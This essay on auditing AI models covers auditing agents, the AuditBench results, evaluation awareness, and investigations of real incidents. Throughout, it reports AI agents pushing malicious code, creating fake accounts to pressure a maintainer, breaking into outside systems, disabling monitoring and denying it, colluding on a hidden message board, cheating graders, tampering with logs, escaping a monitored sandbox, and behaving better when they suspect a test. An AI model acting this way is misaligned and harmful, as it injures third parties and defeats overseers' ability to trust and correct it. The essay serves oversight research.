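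Whether the agent closes the claim of someone who was a day late depends on the particular w. This resembles the case of the calculator that fetches its rate from the vendor's server, except that here the city may have w on its own disk. Even with w, the auditor can compute the model's response to any one letter but can't look up a rule about deadlines, because no address in the file holds one. The auditor can't try every letter either, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Many systems also choose at random among likely responses, so the same letter can lead to different results on different days.

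The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran into a case like this in July 2026, after giving Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. An audit of the test environment would have shown that the model could reach the internet, but it couldn't have shown how often the model would misuse that access.

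Sometimes the failure is in the code around the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An ordinary audit of the settings could have caught the misconfiguration without anyone understanding the models' weights.

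If the city changes the code so that `close_claim` runs only after a caseworker approves, "no claim closes without approval" becomes a statement about the code, which an auditor can prove. This works only if the agent can't change the code or settings that enforce the rule. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that OpenAI's agents disabled safety monitoring during routine coding tasks, and that one denied having done so. `draft_letter` is harder to restrict than `close_claim`, because a permission check can't distinguish a helpful letter from one that persuades a claimant not to appeal.

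### Agents that look for hidden behavior

Auditors can't find a behavior by reading a model's weights, so they mostly look for it by putting the model in many invented situations. AI agents can do much of this work. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, a person writes a short instruction about what to probe. An auditing model then simulates a realistic environment with tools, runs the target model in it, adjusts to what the target does, and picks out the most interesting transcripts for a person to read. UK AISI used Petri to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked systems outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

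A transcript is good evidence that a behavior exists, because anyone with access to the model can set up the same situation again. It doesn't show what share of bad behaviors the audit detected, since nobody has a complete list of the bad things Astra might do. To measure this detection rate, researchers train a behavior into a model themselves and see whether an auditor finds it.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents in this way. One wrote tests for a behavior that a researcher had named, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. Another held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviors. The third investigated a single model with a hidden objective, using chat, data analysis and tools that examine the model's internals, and succeeded in 13% of its attempts. Three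 of four human teams had found that model's objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. They trained two of the copies on thousands of example conversations that showed the behavior, and the other two on 40,000 documents about fictional tests that had found it. Training on the documents was enough to make the model behave that way. Someone who audited only the training data would have found the descriptions, but would still have had to guess that a model trained on a description acts it out. The researchers also trained each copy, in one of two ways, not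 to admit the behavior when asked.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the planted behavior. A run succeeded if another model judged that any of the guesses matched that behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every target and every set of tools.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
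|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the target | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal state meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Forced openings for the target's answers, written in bulk by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Invented user messages that the target itself writes, collected in bulk | 53.2% |
| Plain text for the target to continue outside a chat, written in bulk | 58.0% |

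The improvement in the last three rows came from the helper model. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often ignored the tool. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled the agent. With the Petri summaries, it probed the target only about a third as often and found the animal welfare behavior in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. But the summaries helped it identify a model that gives in to users who are wrong, which it did in 41 runs instead of 17.

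Access to a model's internals gave the auditing agent limited help. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, these tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate. The target's training affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs against the easiest group of models and 22.2% against the hardest. Nobody knows which group a model that acquired a hidden behavior outside an experiment would resemble. It might be harder to audit than either, because training in a single narrow behavior leaves traces that a behavior acquired gradually in ordinary training may not leave.

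### False accusations

AuditBench's main results don't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model, because every target has a planted behavior. This gap is worse because the agent makes ten guesses per run. If each successful run names the planted behavior once, an agent with a 35.5% success rate names it in 3.55% of its guesses. Some of the other guesses may describe quirks that Llama already had before the experiment, but nobody counted them. A safety team that received such a report would have to investigate ten accusations without knowing how many were true.

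The row with the lowest score shows one source of false accusations. Targets that researchers had pushed toward honesty often falsely confessed to misbehavior, and the agent wasted effort on these leads. A model's confession therefore needs the same checking as any other claim. The agent also misread correct evidence. One model gets drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this growing enthusiasm, but agents reported that the model was flattering its users.

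Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included clean models. A person working with an auditing agent examined models for signs that they were trying to sabotage Anthropic, and together they identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the two benign models. Including clean models is the right design, but two are far too few to show how often the auditor accuses innocent models. An auditor that accuses 77% of innocent models would still clear both about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also weren't trained to conceal their sabotage, so the result doesn't carry over to a model that hides it.

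### Models that recognize a test

A language model can often detect from its input that a situation is artificial, so it doesn't need stored test profiles like Volkswagen's. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

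The figures in this paragraph come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Written reasoning, which auditors use to find out why a model did something, is also becoming less complete. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In a simulation with weak protections, AISI asked models to break out of an isolated environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. It escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried (about 16% of all runs), compared with less than 15% for earlier models when they tried.

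A clean result could be much weaker evidence because of the 96% of runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test. If a model misbehaves in a share p of real situations and behaves the same way in tests, 1,000 clean test runs put p below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But if it always behaves well when it has considered that it might be in a test, only the other 40 runs are informative, and the bound rises to about 3/40, or 7.5%.

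That is the worst case, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual. Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in comparable real use, when an agent encountered a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, so these tests made the models look less safe than they were. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation measured raised its results substantially if the description was correct and lowered them substantially if it was wrong.

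A small experiment with a newer model fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made hardly any difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The sentence tells the model what the benchmark measures, the kind of information that mattered in OpenAI's experiment. peralice calls the work very tentative. While checking another set of results, peralice found from the code that automated graders were right to accuse Fable 5.2, which had claimed to use different numbers from the ones in its program. peralice had first assumed the graders were wrong because Fable's account of its solutions sounded so honest.

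cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internals connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic has published how often this awareness influences the model, but not the direction or size of the effect. Without that information, informed organizations can disagree about why a model's behavior improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in simulations of the July incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or better recognition of tests explains this.

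The Cheema analysis suggests that even if access to a model's internals seldom leads an agent to a hidden behavior, it may show which clean transcripts to discount. AuditBench didn't measure this use.

When a model recognizes a test, this weakens evidence of bad behavior much less than evidence of good behavior. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt AISI's hacking exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but its arguments for this were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5 had already behaved this way on the real internet, so an auditor who dismissed every such transcript would have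 missed a valid warning.

### What counts as a hidden problem

An auditor can check the benefits calculator against the city's published rules. For a similar check of the letter-reading agent, the city would have to write down how a good caseworker treats every kind of claimant. The city would probably fail, because even a payment rule is hard to specify.

AuditBench avoids the problem by treating whatever the researchers planted as the right answer. Outside the benchmark, people would disagree about whether some of the planted behaviors are faults. One model "always flatters the user in a sensible and appropriate way". Another is skeptical about specific laws to regulate AI, as many people are, and a third withholds information from users who might harm animals. A developer might want that last behavior while a farmer might not. The auditing agent can't settle the question by running more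 conversations.

The auditor can report what the model does, with transcripts, and leave the judgment to someone else. A secret behavior is easier to criticize than an open one. One of the AuditBench models praises Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, and a buyer doesn't need a theory of good behavior to object to that. The auditor can also test the model against its developer's own published standard. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. This is nearly as precise as the requirement that a payment not depend on fields the rules don't mention. But the developer chose this standard, as platforms choose theirs in the EU's audits.

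### METR at OpenAI

People investigating an incident have an advantage over auditors because they already know that something went wrong. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

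The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, had used an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task in the test. It says they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and that some tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* counts more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

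The investigators needed the messages, the transcripts and the agents' written reasoning for this account, which no audit of the agents' code could have produced. The written reasoning changed the explanation for the break-in. In July OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they broke in mainly to understand how the scoring program worked. Both motives lead to the same break-in, as with the Fiat's timer, but a developer would change different things in training to prevent each motive.

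noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a METR article published in October, Rein (2026) concludes that investigators should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and outputs as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display them as they would any other security-critical system. Rein also notes that models are still fairly bad at hiding what they've done, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence.

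Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, enough to read about 15% of the board at one minute per message if they do nothing else. An inquiry of this size therefore has to sample or let software do much of the reading. Anthropic's review of its own incidents shows how AI tools can help and where they fail. The company first had an agentic search pick out about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic noticed the gap only while putting together records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that stood out. This second scan found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since a scan that catches only half of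 such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time.

OpenAI could redact METR's report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from exceptions it marks. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* considers such terms far too restrictive and wants the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR has also worked with much less access. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's October review of a risk assessment by Anthropic relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the developer's report can check its argument but can't discover a transcript that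 the developer overlooked.

### Who audits the auditor

One argument for AI auditors is scale. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 years of full-time work. AuditBench required more than 11,000 investigations, and a human team can't investigate the same model twice without remembering the answer. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that human evaluators are already struggling to keep up with the pace of AI development and the cost of computing. If nobody would otherwise read the transcripts, an agent that finds a third of the problems is a large improvement. Its best findings come with transcripts, so people can act on them without having to trust the agent.

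The case against auditing agents is that their errors matter most where nobody checks, and at scale most of their work goes unchecked. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million transcripts of Claude models' behavior, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Models from different companies share many of their errors, and models from the same family may share even more. If training has taught both the auditor and the audited model that some kind of conduct is acceptable, the auditor has no reason to flag it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped to debug the software that evaluated them, which would have given a misaligned model a chance to sabotage it. An auditing agent can also take shortcuts, as other agents do. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI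 found cheating in all of its capability tests. An agent that expects a grader to reward a thorough-looking report may write one without investigating.

Supporters and skeptics of AI auditors mostly have different kinds of claim in mind. The case for AI auditors holds when a report comes with evidence, such as a transcript of a model attacking a stranger's server. The skeptics are right about claims that something is absent, such as the report that 481 million transcripts contain nothing worse, because these depend entirely on the auditor's detection rate.

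People can verify an auditor by testing it on models whose behavior they already know, which avoids an endless chain of further auditors. Treutlein and colleagues' experiment was such a test, but it used only five models. To show with 95% confidence that an auditor falsely accuses fewer than 1% of clean models, a laboratory would need to test it on 299 clean models without a single false accusation. The laboratory would also need models with many kinds of behavior planted by several training methods, since success rates in AuditBench depended heavily on the method. The audited model and the auditor should come from different developers, and a person should check a sample of the cases that the auditor dismissed as well as those it reported.

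The auditor might also recognize these trials and work harder on them than on real audits. The laboratory could guard against this by mixing the planted cases, unlabeled, into the auditor's ordinary work. In a scan of millions of transcripts, a few hundred realistic fakes would add little work. If the auditor caught only 60% of them, the laboratory would know that a clean report on the real transcripts could have missed about 40% of any misbehavior resembling the fakes.
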